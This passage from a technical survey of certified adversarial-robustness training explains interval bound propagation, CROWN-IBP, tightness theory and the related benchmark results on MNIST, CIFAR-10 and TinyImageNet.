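Again the sum is over the hidden layers, each with its own α and β. With τ = 0.5, there is no penalty while both ratios lie between 1/2 and 2. Neither ratio is enough alone. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, nine of them inactive with center −1 and one active with center 9. The centers sum to zero, so α is 1 and adds no penalty. But the squared distances from the average are 81 for the active neuron and 9 in total for the inactive ones, so β is 9 and the layer gets a penalty of 0.5 − 0.11 = 0.39. If instead five neurons have center 1 and five have center −1, both ratios are 1. Shi and colleagues apply this penalty only if a layer has at least one active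 and one inactive neuron, because almost all neurons are unstable at the start.

The complete training loss is

IBP loss + λ · (tightness penalty + balance penalty), with λ = λ₀ · (1 − ε/ε_target).

The weight λ falls from λ₀ to 0 as ε rises to its target, and the rest of the run uses the IBP loss alone. λ₀ is 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on TinyImageNet. The exact value is not critical, since the mean verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 stayed between 65.42% and 66.91% for λ₀ from 0.1 to 2.

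### Results in 160 epochs and fewer

The 160-epoch schedule for CIFAR-10 has one epoch of warm-up, 80 of ramp-up and 79 at the full ε. Shi and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005, multiplied by 0.2 after epochs 120 and 140. On CIFAR-10 they trained at the test radius, because training at a radius 10% larger, as earlier work did, made little difference in their runs.

The table gives the verified error of CNN-7, computed with IBP. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are means over five runs. All three methods use batch normalization in every layer, so plain IBP here is already better than the earlier versions.

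| Test | Epochs | Plain IBP | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | IBP with the new initialization and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 70 | 12.03% | 12.04% | 11.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 70 | 69.88% | 71.29% | 68.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 160 | 67.01% | 69.67% | 65.58% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 80 | 82.84% | 83.35% | 82.36% |

On CIFAR-10 with 160 epochs, the mean verified error over five runs is 65.58%, which is 1.4 points lower than with plain IBP. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.3 points for both methods. Standard accuracy also rose, from 46.20% to 48.28%. Later papers usually quote the verified error of the best run, 65.03%. Earlier work mostly reported single runs, including the 66.62% that Xu and colleagues reached with CROWN-IBP in 2,000 epochs, and the five-run mean is lower than that too.

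The TinyImageNet result calls for more caution. It improves on the 84.14% that Xu and colleagues reached in 800 epochs, but plain IBP with full batch normalization already reaches 82.84%. Xu and colleagues also cropped the images to 56 by 56 pixels, while Shi and colleagues used the full 64 by 64. The new initialization and penalties account for only about half a point, and there are no repeated runs to show how much of that is chance.

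The verified error on CIFAR-10 also fell at other radii, from 48.75% to 47.15% at 2/255 and from 76.36% to 75.52% at 16/255. At 2/255, though, CROWN-IBP reached a lower error, 43.61%, when it kept its linear relaxation for the whole run and computed each margin separately.

Shi and colleagues estimated the training time for CIFAR-10 on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The penalties raise the time per epoch from 54.8 to 64.0 seconds until the ramp-up ends. The whole run takes 9,512 seconds, or about 2.6 hours, compared with 8,748 seconds for plain IBP and 10,641 for CROWN-IBP on the same schedule. By their estimate, the 2,000-epoch run of Xu and colleagues takes about 58 hours of GPU time, 22 times as much, and the 3,200-epoch CROWN-IBP run of Zhang and colleagues takes about 101 hours.

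### CROWN-IBP on a short schedule

Shi and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP with loss fusion to plain IBP on three architectures and several schedules, and CROWN-IBP had the higher verified error in 11 of 15 cases. On CIFAR-10, it was worse in all six, by one to three points. The differences on MNIST were mostly within the variation between runs. The results are surprising because CROWN-IBP was introduced to stabilize early training, which one would expect to help most when the ramp-up is short.

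Loss fusion seems responsible for much of this. In a separate 160-epoch test on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP with full batch normalization had a verified error of 66.93% without loss fusion and 68.8% with it. The unfused version roughly matched plain IBP but needed much more computation per epoch. Xu and colleagues had seen no harm from loss fusion, but their runs were more than ten times as long.

Adding the IBP initialization and the penalties to CROWN-IBP made no significant difference. Shi and colleagues attribute this to CROWN-IBP's bounds, which are already tighter than IBP's, and to its linear relaxation, which is exact for active as well as inactive neurons, so switching neurons off lowers the loss by less. In their CIFAR-10 test, about 19% of the neurons in a CROWN-IBP network were active without a balance penalty.

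### Which of the changes matter

To separate the effects of the changes, Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different combinations of them. They reported the mean verified error of five runs for each combination.

| Batch normalization | IBP initialization | Penalties | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | None | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Convolutions only | No | None | 71.12% | 69.21% |
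| Every layer | No | None | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| Every layer | Yes | None | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| Every layer | Yes | Tightness | 68.96% | 66.74% |
| Every layer | Yes | Balance | 69.38% | 66.46% |
| Every layer | No | Both | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| Every layer | Yes | Both | 68.81% | 65.58% |

On the longer schedule, batch normalization gave the largest gain. Adding it to the convolutions lowered the verified error by only 0.2 points, but adding it to the one fully connected layer, where earlier networks had omitted it, lowered the error by another 2.2 points.

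The initialization alone did not help. It lowered the verified error by 0.3 points with 70 epochs, which is within the spread between runs, and raised it by 0.6 with 160, about twice the standard deviation between runs. Together with the two penalties, it lowered the error by 0.5 points with 70 epochs and 0.8 with 160. The initialization, which is derived from the difference gain, contributed least in this network. It may matter more in deeper networks, where the intervals grow through more layers. With a ResNeXt, a residual architecture, on TinyImageNet, it lowered the verified error on the training images, especially in the early epochs.

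### A ramp instead of a ReLU

Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, also observed that most neurons die during IBP training, and warned that this could limit what the network can represent. A ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, so a neuron's output interval can have zero width only when the neuron is off. They replaced ReLU with a parameterized ramp function, ParamRamp, which is flat on both sides. It outputs 0 for negative inputs, the input itself between 0 and a trainable limit r, and r for anything larger.

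With ParamRamp, a neuron's output interval can have zero width at 0 or at r. A layer whose intervals all have zero width can still carry information about the image, because some neurons output 0 and others r. With ReLU, every neuron in such a layer outputs 0.

In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, ParamRamp reached a verified error of 67.09% with IBP training and 65.08% with CROWN-IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 10.88% and 10.61% on MNIST at ε = 0.4. The CROWN-IBP errors were 1.9 and 1.5 points lower than those of the original ReLU version. But Lyu and colleagues verified their networks with a tighter linear method instead of IBP, so the activation function may not account for the whole difference. They also trained for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, and ParamRamp added 9% to the training time of IBP and 51% to that of CROWN-IBP. Shi and colleagues got within half a point of the best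 ParamRamp result on both data sets with ordinary ReLUs and much shorter training.

### What later work has kept

Certified training has largely adopted the recipe of Shi and colleagues, but not ParamRamp. CTBENCH applies the IBP initialization, the ramp-up penalties and full batch normalization to every certified training method it covers. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues wrote that all the leading methods use the penalties and that CNN-7 is the de facto standard network for comparisons. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* describes the 160-epoch schedule as widely adapted.

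Plain IBP with these additions is still competitive at large radii. After careful tuning in CTBENCH, it certifies 35.28% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, compared with 35.41% for the best method there. Both results use the MN-BaB verifier.

The best settings vary more than the choice of components. Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search to choose the weight of the penalties and found that CROWN-IBP did better on TinyImageNet with a smaller weight than in earlier work. SABR, which runs IBP only on a small box around an attacked image, did better with longer ramp-ups on CIFAR-10 and shorter ones on TinyImageNet.

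Transformers normally use layer normalization, which is harder to bound than batch normalization because it computes its mean and standard deviation from the input under attack and so isn't an affine map. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark of two small vision transformers that use batch normalization instead. The team behind the α,β-CROWN verifier proposed the benchmark and trained both networks mainly with PGD, adding a weighted IBP loss for one of them.

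Inactive neurons remain, but they may be less harmful than Shi and colleagues believed. Mao and colleagues measured the share of CNN-7's neurons that unchanged MNIST images activate, which is 42.99% after ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP, two newer methods that combine IBP with adversarial attacks, left fewer neurons active than plain IBP but had better standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP. The researchers suggest that what matters is whether training can keep the neurons that a task needs. On CIFAR-10 at large ε, none of the certified methods they tested kept more neurons active, and they recommend further work on the ramp-up penalties.

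## How training makes the loose bounds tight

The first explanation for IBP's success is that training changes the network until interval bounds are tight on it. An ordinary network has many paths whose effects cancel, as in network A of the two-network example, and IBP's bounds are loose because they don't account for the cancellation. The IBP loss falls when such paths disappear, so gradient descent can move towards weights like those of network B, on which IBP is exact. The looseness would then matter only in the first epochs.

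### IBP against a nearly exact solver

Gowal and colleagues checked this by verifying their best networks twice, once with IBP and once with the far more precise mixed-integer solver, limited to 10 minutes per image. The last column shows what share of the images that the solver proved safe were also proved safe by IBP.

| Test | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, solver | Share of the solver's proofs that IBP also finds |
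|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 99.3% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 98.5% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 97.2% |

At the larger radii, the solver lowers the verified error by less than half a percentage point. The clear exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP fails to verify about one in eight of the examples that the solver verifies.

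The solver can run out of time, so its figure is still an upper limit on the true error. An attack gives a lower limit. Zhang and colleagues trained large IBP networks with κ falling from 1 to 0. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the error under a 200-step PGD attack was 7.37%, including images misclassified without an attack, and the error verified by IBP was 8.73%. On CIFAR-10, the PGD and verified errors were 68.73% and 70.81% at ε = 8/255, and 50.40% and 55.19% at ε = 2/255. Even a perfect verifier could therefore lower IBP's figure by at most 1.4, 2.1 and 4.8 points, respectively, with the gap again widest at 2/255.

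Gowal and colleagues also tracked the bounds while training a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on 13 random points in a square. They densely sampled the input box around one point to find the outputs the network could produce. The IBP box was much too large at first, but it tightened around those outputs as training went on.

These comparisons don't directly measure how tight the bounds are, because verified error only counts the images that a method fails to prove safe. IBP can compute an interval twice as wide as necessary and still prove an image safe if the margin is large enough.

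### Why CROWN can do worse than IBP

A network adapted to interval bounds isn't necessarily easy for other methods to verify. Zhang and colleagues verified four-layer IBP-trained networks with IBP, with CROWN, and with the linear relaxation of Eric Wong and colleagues, which gives the upper and lower bounding lines of an unstable ReLU the same slope. The table gives the verified errors.

| Test | Wong relaxation | CROWN | IBP |
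|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 8.90% | 7.05% | 5.83% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 45.37% | 24.17% | 7.37% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 97.77% | 65.26% | 10.68% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 99.98% | 99.57% | 16.76% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 62.94% | 60.83% | 58.75% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 91.44% | 82.68% | 73.34% |

CROWN's bounds are usually much tighter than IBP's, but on MNIST at ε = 0.3 CROWN fails to certify more than half of the images that IBP certifies. At ε = 0.4 it certifies almost no images.

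This can happen at a single neuron. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 2. IBP gives the output the interval from 0 to 2, which is exact. CROWN's upper line runs from (−1, 0) to (2, 2). Because 2 is greater than |−1|, the 2018 rule gives the lower line slope 1, so the lower line is z itself. At z = −1 that line equals −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative value.

Whether this is a problem depends on the other terms in the margin. The table compares the lower bounds for two margins built from this neuron. A residual connection could produce the second margin.

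| Method | Bound on ReLU(z) + 0.5 | Bound on ReLU(z) − z + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IBP | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| CROWN, lower slope 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| CROWN, lower slope 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

In the second margin, z appears twice with opposite signs. The sloped line keeps the dependence on z, so the two terms cancel and the bound is exact, while the IBP bound is loose by 2. In the first margin nothing cancels, and the sloped line only adds an error of 1. IBP training favors weights with little cancellation, so on an IBP-trained network the sloped lines add a lot of error and remove little.

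In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu and colleagues prove that CROWN's bounds can be looser than IBP's because of the lines it uses. IBP is a special case of CROWN. If both lines of every neuron are horizontal, one at the neuron's lowest output and one at its highest, CROWN computes exactly the IBP bounds. Replacing a neuron's lines never loosens the final bounds if, over the whole input interval, the new lower line is nowhere below the old one and the new upper line is nowhere above the old one. The slope-1 lower line doesn't meet this condition, because it is above the horizontal line at 0 for positive z but below it for negative z. For an unstable neuron, the horizontal lower line at 0 and the sloped upper line together meet the condition. With this choice, CROWN and CROWN-IBP are at least as tight as IBP on every network.

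They tested the choice on a large IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Full CROWN needed more memory than the graphics card's 12 GB and took about half an hour per image on a CPU, so they used variants that need less memory and time. One of them, linear bound propagation (LBP), carries linear bounds forward one layer at a time. CROWN-LBP uses LBP for the hidden layers and a CROWN backward pass for the margins.

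| Method | Verified error, 2018 slope rule | Verified error, horizontal lower line | Mean margin bound, 2018 slope rule | Mean margin bound, horizontal lower line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 70.10% | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | 70.01% | −12.0 | 2.152 |
| LBP | 100% | 70.05% | about −246,000 | 2.128 |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | 69.98% | about −152,000 | 2.152 |

The errors of the sloped lines multiply from layer to layer, so the average bound reaches six digits. With the horizontal lower line, the linear methods beat IBP, as the theorem guarantees, but by at most 0.12 points.

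Lyu and colleagues attribute the small gain to inactive neurons. In an ordinary network, more than 95% of neurons were unstable, and LBP and CROWN were several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP. In an IBP-trained network, most neurons are inactive, and every method gives those the same bound of exactly 0. Their experiment with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, supports this explanation. With leaky ReLU in place of ReLU, CROWN-LBP lowered the verified error of an IBP-trained network on CIFAR-10 from 52.02% to 47.26% at 2/255, but by only 0.6 points at 8/255.

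On an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier, the 2018 rule usually gave tighter bounds than the horizontal line. The best lines therefore depend on the training method, and a poor CROWN result on an IBP-trained network is weak evidence that the network is not robust.

### Measuring tightness

Verified errors mix two things, how wide the intervals are and how large the margins are. Mao and colleagues separated them in their 2023 theory by comparing widths directly. For two linear layers, the tightness of each output is the exact radius divided by the radius that IBP computes:

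τ = |W₂W₁|ε / (|W₂||W₁|ε)

Tightness τ lies between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.5, network A has an exact radius of 1 and an IBP radius of 2, so its τ is 0.5. Network B has τ = 1, with or without its ReLUs. A continuous classifier is robust on a box exactly when the smallest correct interval of every margin stays positive. If τ = 1 on all margins, IBP can therefore certify the network whenever it is robust on the box.

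Rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change the tightness τ, so Shi and colleagues' initialization, which controls the interval widths, can't raise it. With that initialization, the IBP loss of an untrained network hardly changes as the network gets wider or deeper, but τ still falls steeply.

### When IBP is exact

For two linear layers, τ equals 1 on every box if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have opposite signs. Non-negative weights meet this condition, but weights with mixed signs can too.

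The condition is more restrictive than it looks. Take two inputs, two outputs and one hidden neuron k, and assume all the weights involved are nonzero. Four paths run through k, one for each pair of input and output, and each path's value is the product of its two weights. Each weight appears in exactly two paths, so the product of the four path values is a square and therefore positive. If IBP is exact, each path value has the same sign as the corresponding entry of W₂W₁. The product of these four entries must then also be positive, so any three of their signs determine the fourth.

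In a d by d matrix, this leaves only the signs of one row and one column free, or 2d − 1 out of d². For d = 10, that is 19 signs out of 100. For a matrix that maps the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image to nine margins, it is 3,080 out of 27,648. Any two margins must then have the same sign pattern across the inputs or exactly opposite patterns. If brightening one pixel raises both margins, brightening any other pixel must either raise both or lower both.

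A network can avoid this in two ways. First, the argument holds only for nonzero weights, and a network with enough hidden neurons can use zero weights to reserve some of them for particular inputs. If the first layer copies each input to its own neuron, IBP is exact whatever the second layer does. Second, an inactive ReLU neuron removes its paths from both the true width and the IBP width. If h₂ in network A were inactive, x₁ would reach the margin by only one path and nothing would cancel. Switching neurons off can therefore raise tightness, and because different images switch off different neurons, a ReLU network can respond to different images with different sign patterns.

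### From random weights to trained ones

An untrained network is far from meeting the sign condition. Suppose a two-layer linear network has n hidden neurons and independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero. The true effect of an input on an output is a sum of n random terms of both signs, which partly cancel, so its typical size grows like √n. IBP adds the n absolute values and gets a sum that grows like n. Mao and colleagues derive the exact ratio of the expected radii:

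τ(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. With two hidden neurons the ratio is 0.79, and with 500 it is 0.056, so the IBP intervals are about 18 times too wide.

Depth loosens the bounds more than width does. For L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has n neurons, τ is provably at most τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋. For six layers with 500 neurons, this limit is 0.056³, or about 0.0002. ReLUs tighten the bounds a little, because about half of the hidden neurons are inactive for any given image. For two layers, they raise τ by a factor that approaches √2, and simulations gave 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

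The extra loss that comes from the intervals is the IBP loss at ε minus the ordinary loss. Mao and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a small gradient step that reduces this extra loss never lowers the tightness of a linear network, to first order. One condition is that the ratio of true to IBP width is the same for every pair of input and output. The other is that changes to the weights affect the IBP widths much more, in relative terms, than the true widths. For example, if the absolute effects of all inputs on any output add up to at most 1, the relative gradient of the true widths must be at most a fifth of that of the IBP widths. Both conditions are strong, and because the theorem describes single steps, it doesn't show that training ever reaches τ = 1. The researchers have since checked all the proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, but how well the conditions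 describe real networks remains open.

### Tightness in trained ReLU networks

Finding the smallest correct box for a ReLU network takes too much computation, so Mao and colleagues use a local version of tightness. On a small enough box around an image, no neuron changes state, so the network is linear there and the formula for linear layers applies with the inactive neurons left out. They compared the resulting estimate with the exact value from a mixed-integer solver on small three-layer networks. On MNIST, the relative error was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and 2.2% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was about 1.2% too high for a network trained with IBP.

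In three-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05, tightness rose with the radius under IBP until it reached 0.98, but barely changed under PGD adversarial training. Adversarial training uses no interval bounds, so its loss doesn't penalize cancelling paths.

The next table covers a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 and adds three methods between the two extremes. COLT combines adversarial training with a tighter relaxation and uses no IBP bounds. IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates a smaller box. Mao and colleagues took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier literature, so those may have been verified differently.

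| Training method | ε | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
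| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

The tightness values for IBP-trained networks agree with the solver comparison, although the two results come from different networks. At 8/255 the intervals are only about 2% too wide, and the solver verified few images that IBP missed. At 2/255 they are about 25% too wide, and the solver verified many more. After PGD training, the intervals at 2/255 are about 1,000 times too wide, which helps explain why verifiers can prove so little about adversarially trained networks.

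### The price in accuracy

At both radii in the table, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, it is 18 points lower with IBP training than with PGD training. The sign condition may explain this, since a network with τ close to 1 can use only a small part of the functions its weights could otherwise express. Mao and colleagues describe the pressure towards tightness as strong regularization, a constraint that limits how freely the network can fit the data. The table alone can't show that tightness causes the loss, because the methods also differ in other ways.

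A more direct test varies one setting of SABR, the parameter λ, which sets the size of the box it propagates. The box ranges from a single attacked point at λ = 0 (PGD training) to the full box at λ = 1 (IBP). When Mao and colleagues lowered λ for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, tightness fell sharply and standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose, until tightness dropped below 0.5 at λ = 0.4. Tightness depended mostly on the size of the propagated box, λε, and much less on ε itself.

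Whether high tightness improves certified accuracy depends on the radius. In the experiments with three-layer networks, the high tightness that IBP training produced lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and raised it from 0.01 (about 2.6/255). In the four-layer table, IBP has lower standard and certified accuracy than SABR at 2/255, but at 8/255 it certifies almost as many images as SABR and more than COLT or IBP-R. A network with τ = 0.033 can have a certified accuracy of 62% only because the verifier is much more precise than IBP. The methods that Melis and colleagues count as leading all build on IBP but generally produce less tightness than plain IBP training, so they depend on such verifiers.

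### Width helps more than depth

Cancelling paths are hard to avoid in a narrow network. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that compresses d-dimensional data into k neurons and then reconstructs it. Photographs, for example, have many pixels but vary in far fewer dimensions. If the data varies in only k dimensions, the network can reconstruct every point exactly, but it enlarges a box around the point. When the k directions are random and d is large, the radius of the smallest box containing every possible output grows by a factor of about √(2k/π), and the IBP radius by about 2k/π. For k = 50, these factors are 5.6 and 32. With as many hidden neurons as inputs, the network can copy its input and neither box grows. A hidden layer wide enough to reconstruct the data exactly may therefore still be too narrow to keep the boxes from growing.

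IBP-trained networks with 3 to 13 layers were compared on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Certified accuracy on the training images, with IBP as the verifier, peaked at 7 layers. Extra layers should make the training images easier to fit, so the drop beyond 7 points to regularization. Tightness fell quickly up to 7 layers and then rose again, which suggests that training had to restrict the deeper networks more to keep the bounds usable. As width increased from half to 16 times the usual, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, by smaller and smaller amounts, while tightness declined slowly.

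The gains on test images are smaller. The table compares the standard seven-layer network with versions that have two or four times as many neurons per layer, verified using MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Test | Method | Width | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | IBP | 1× to 4× | 97.44% to 97.66% | 93.26% to 93.35% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | SABR | 1× to 4× | 98.82% to 98.48% | 93.38% to 93.85% |
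| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | IBP | 1× to 2× | 67.93% to 68.06% | 55.85% to 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | IBP-R | 1× to 2× | 78.43% to 80.46% | 60.87% to 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | IBP | 1× to 2× | 47.35% to 47.83% | 34.17% to 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | SABR | 1× to 2× | 50.78% to 51.56% | 34.12% to 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | IBP | 1× to 2× | 25.33% to 25.40% | 19.46% to 19.92% |

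Mao and colleagues write that the extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but IBP at 8/255 lost 0.2 points. Most of the other gains are below one point, about as much as runs can differ by chance. Mao and colleagues argue that the gains still matter because several years of new training methods brought improvements of similar size on MNIST. The effect is much clearer in a small fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Widening its layers from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and standard accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31%, while tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803.

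### What a network with tight intervals can represent

Although tightness is a strong constraint, Baader and colleagues proved that IBP-verifiable networks can approximate any continuous function to within any chosen tolerance δ. Mirman and colleagues proved that with no tolerance, this fails even for three points on a line. A small example shows why the two results are consistent.

Three points at −2, 0 and 2 have the labels negative, positive and negative. The function f(x) = 1 − |x| classifies them correctly and changes sign at −1 and 1, halfway between neighbors, so it is robust at every radius a below 1. A ReLU network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the box from −a to a, the true minimum is 1 − a. IBP bounds the two ReLUs separately, as if both could equal a at the same time, and gets a lower bound of 1 − 2a. It therefore proves the middle point robust only for a below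 0.5.

For any fixed radius a below 1, some network lets IBP certify all three points. At a = 0.99, for example, the true minimum in the middle box is 0.01. By Baader and colleagues' theorem, there is a network that approximates f and whose interval bounds are off by less than 0.01 on every box, so IBP certifies all three points with it. The same argument works for a = 0.999 with a smaller tolerance, but it may need a different network. Mirman and colleagues prove that no single ReLU network, of any shape, lets IBP certify the three points at every radius below 1. Each network therefore has some radius below 1, perhaps extremely close to 1, at which IBP fails.

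The proof of the impossibility result uses a property of all ReLU networks. If a network has the same output at two different inputs, some box strictly between them has an IBP interval that contains this output. In the three-point problem, a network that is robust at every radius below 1 must be zero at both −1 and 1, because its sign changes there. So some box strictly between −1 and 1 has an IBP interval that contains zero, and IBP can't prove that the network is positive on that box.

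Baader and colleagues construct the network explicitly in their proof. They cut the function horizontally into slices of height δ/2 and build a small network for each slice out of bumps, which equal 1 on one block of a fine grid and fall to 0 before the neighboring grid points. Each small network adds up its bumps and caps the sum at 1. If the sum's whole interval lies above 1, the output is exactly 1 and the accumulated looseness disappears. As a result, only four slices can contribute error to the final bounds, two at the lower end and two at the upper end.

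A network with one hidden layer can't cut off its sums in this way, so it faces the stricter limit on alternating points. The function has to turn each time the labels alternate, and each turn needs neurons that switch on to reverse its slope. A neuron that switches on as x grows stays on for all larger x. The slopes of the active neurons largely cancel in the function itself, but IBP adds their absolute values, so the intervals at the ends of the row become too wide. According to Mirman and colleagues, later work showed that two hidden layers are enough for a theorem like that of Baader and colleagues, and that turning an arbitrary network into one that IBP can verify is NP-hard.

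Neither theorem is very informative about image classifiers. In Baader and colleagues' construction, a grid with just two positions per coordinate would have 2³⁰⁷² points for a CIFAR-10 image, a number with more than 900 digits. Baader and colleagues correctly conclude that if training fails to find an accurate network that IBP can certify, either the network was too small or the optimizer failed. However, any network that fits on a computer could be too small.

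Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy, which they put at about 60% and more than 95% respectively on CIFAR-10. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it concerns boxes that come arbitrarily close to the class boundary, while the benchmarks use one fixed ε. Their preliminary experiments also count against the explanation. The theorem doesn't hold for activation functions that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value, yet replacing ReLU with such functions made networks no easier to train or certify.

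## Why tighter relaxations often train worse

If training makes interval bounds tight, their looseness matters little by the end of a run. This doesn't explain why tighter bounds often produce worse networks, since they estimate the worst-case loss better from the first step. The usual explanation is that training on tighter bounds gives a loss that is harder for gradient descent to minimize.

### Weights that stop growing

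Zhang and colleagues noticed an early sign of this problem in 2019. They trained a small four-layer MNIST network with CROWN-IBP and with the linear relaxation of Eric Wong and colleagues (the Wong relaxation), raising ε linearly from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. For the second convolutional layer, they tracked the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron, which is the largest factor by which the layer can widen an interval.

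With CROWN-IBP, this sum kept growing. With the Wong relaxation, it stayed flat and then began to fall slightly around epoch 40, when ε reached about 0.2. The verified error also started to climb with the Wong relaxation, but rose little with CROWN-IBP. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations over-regularize the network at large ε, keeping the weights too small to fit the data. But the plot covers only one layer of one network, and small weights could be either a cause or a result of failed training.

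### Why a perfect optimizer would prefer tighter bounds

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) showed that the problem must lie partly in the optimization, using hBox, a relaxation at least as tight as IBP on any fixed network. hBox keeps exact formulas through affine layers and stable ReLUs, and replaces only the outputs of unstable ReLUs with intervals.

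With the weights for which IBP certifies the most images, hBox certifies all the same images and perhaps more. A perfect optimizer would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. In practice, a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 83.7% after hBox training and 86.8% after IBP training. The argument applies to a fixed set of images, so overfitting could account for part of the gap on test images.

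### Jumps and curves in the bounds

Jovanović and colleagues propose two properties that matter besides tightness. A relaxation is continuous if its output bounds never jump when the weights change slightly. Its sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. To measure it, they shift the first layer's weights by a step of size t along the gradient and write each output bound as a ratio of polynomials in t. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have.

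A single neuron shows both properties. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is the only weight. The table gives the lower bounds on the margin.

| w | True minimum | IBP | CROWN | Wong relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

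The ReLU's input runs from w − 1 to w + 1. When w is negative, CROWN's rule gives the lower line slope 0, and the bound is 1. When w is positive, the rule gives slope 1, and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero. At w = 0.1, a gradient step increases w. Decreasing w by just over 0.1 would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient doesn't reflect the jump.

The Wong relaxation has no jump because the slope of its lines, here (1 + w)/2, changes gradually. But its bound, (1 + w²)/2, dips at w = 0, while the true minimum is flat.

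hBox jumps for a different reason. Suppose the margin is the difference of two identical neurons, ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox bounds them separately and gives −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons become stable, hBox keeps their formulas, the terms cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. Just below w = 1, the gradient moves w down, away from the exact bound. IBP's bound stays at −2 for larger w, so it is looser but has no jump.

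Deeper networks make the curves worse because each layer multiplies the sensitivity. Adding many fractions with different denominators gives a common denominator of much higher degree. For three affine layers of 100 neurons with ReLUs between them, the formulas of Jovanović and colleagues give a degree of up to 60,000 for CROWN and the Wong relaxation, and up to 20,100 for CROWN-IBP. For IBP and hBox the degree is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. The large degrees are worst-case limits, and the actual shape of the curves also depends on the polynomials' coefficients.

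### Five relaxations compared

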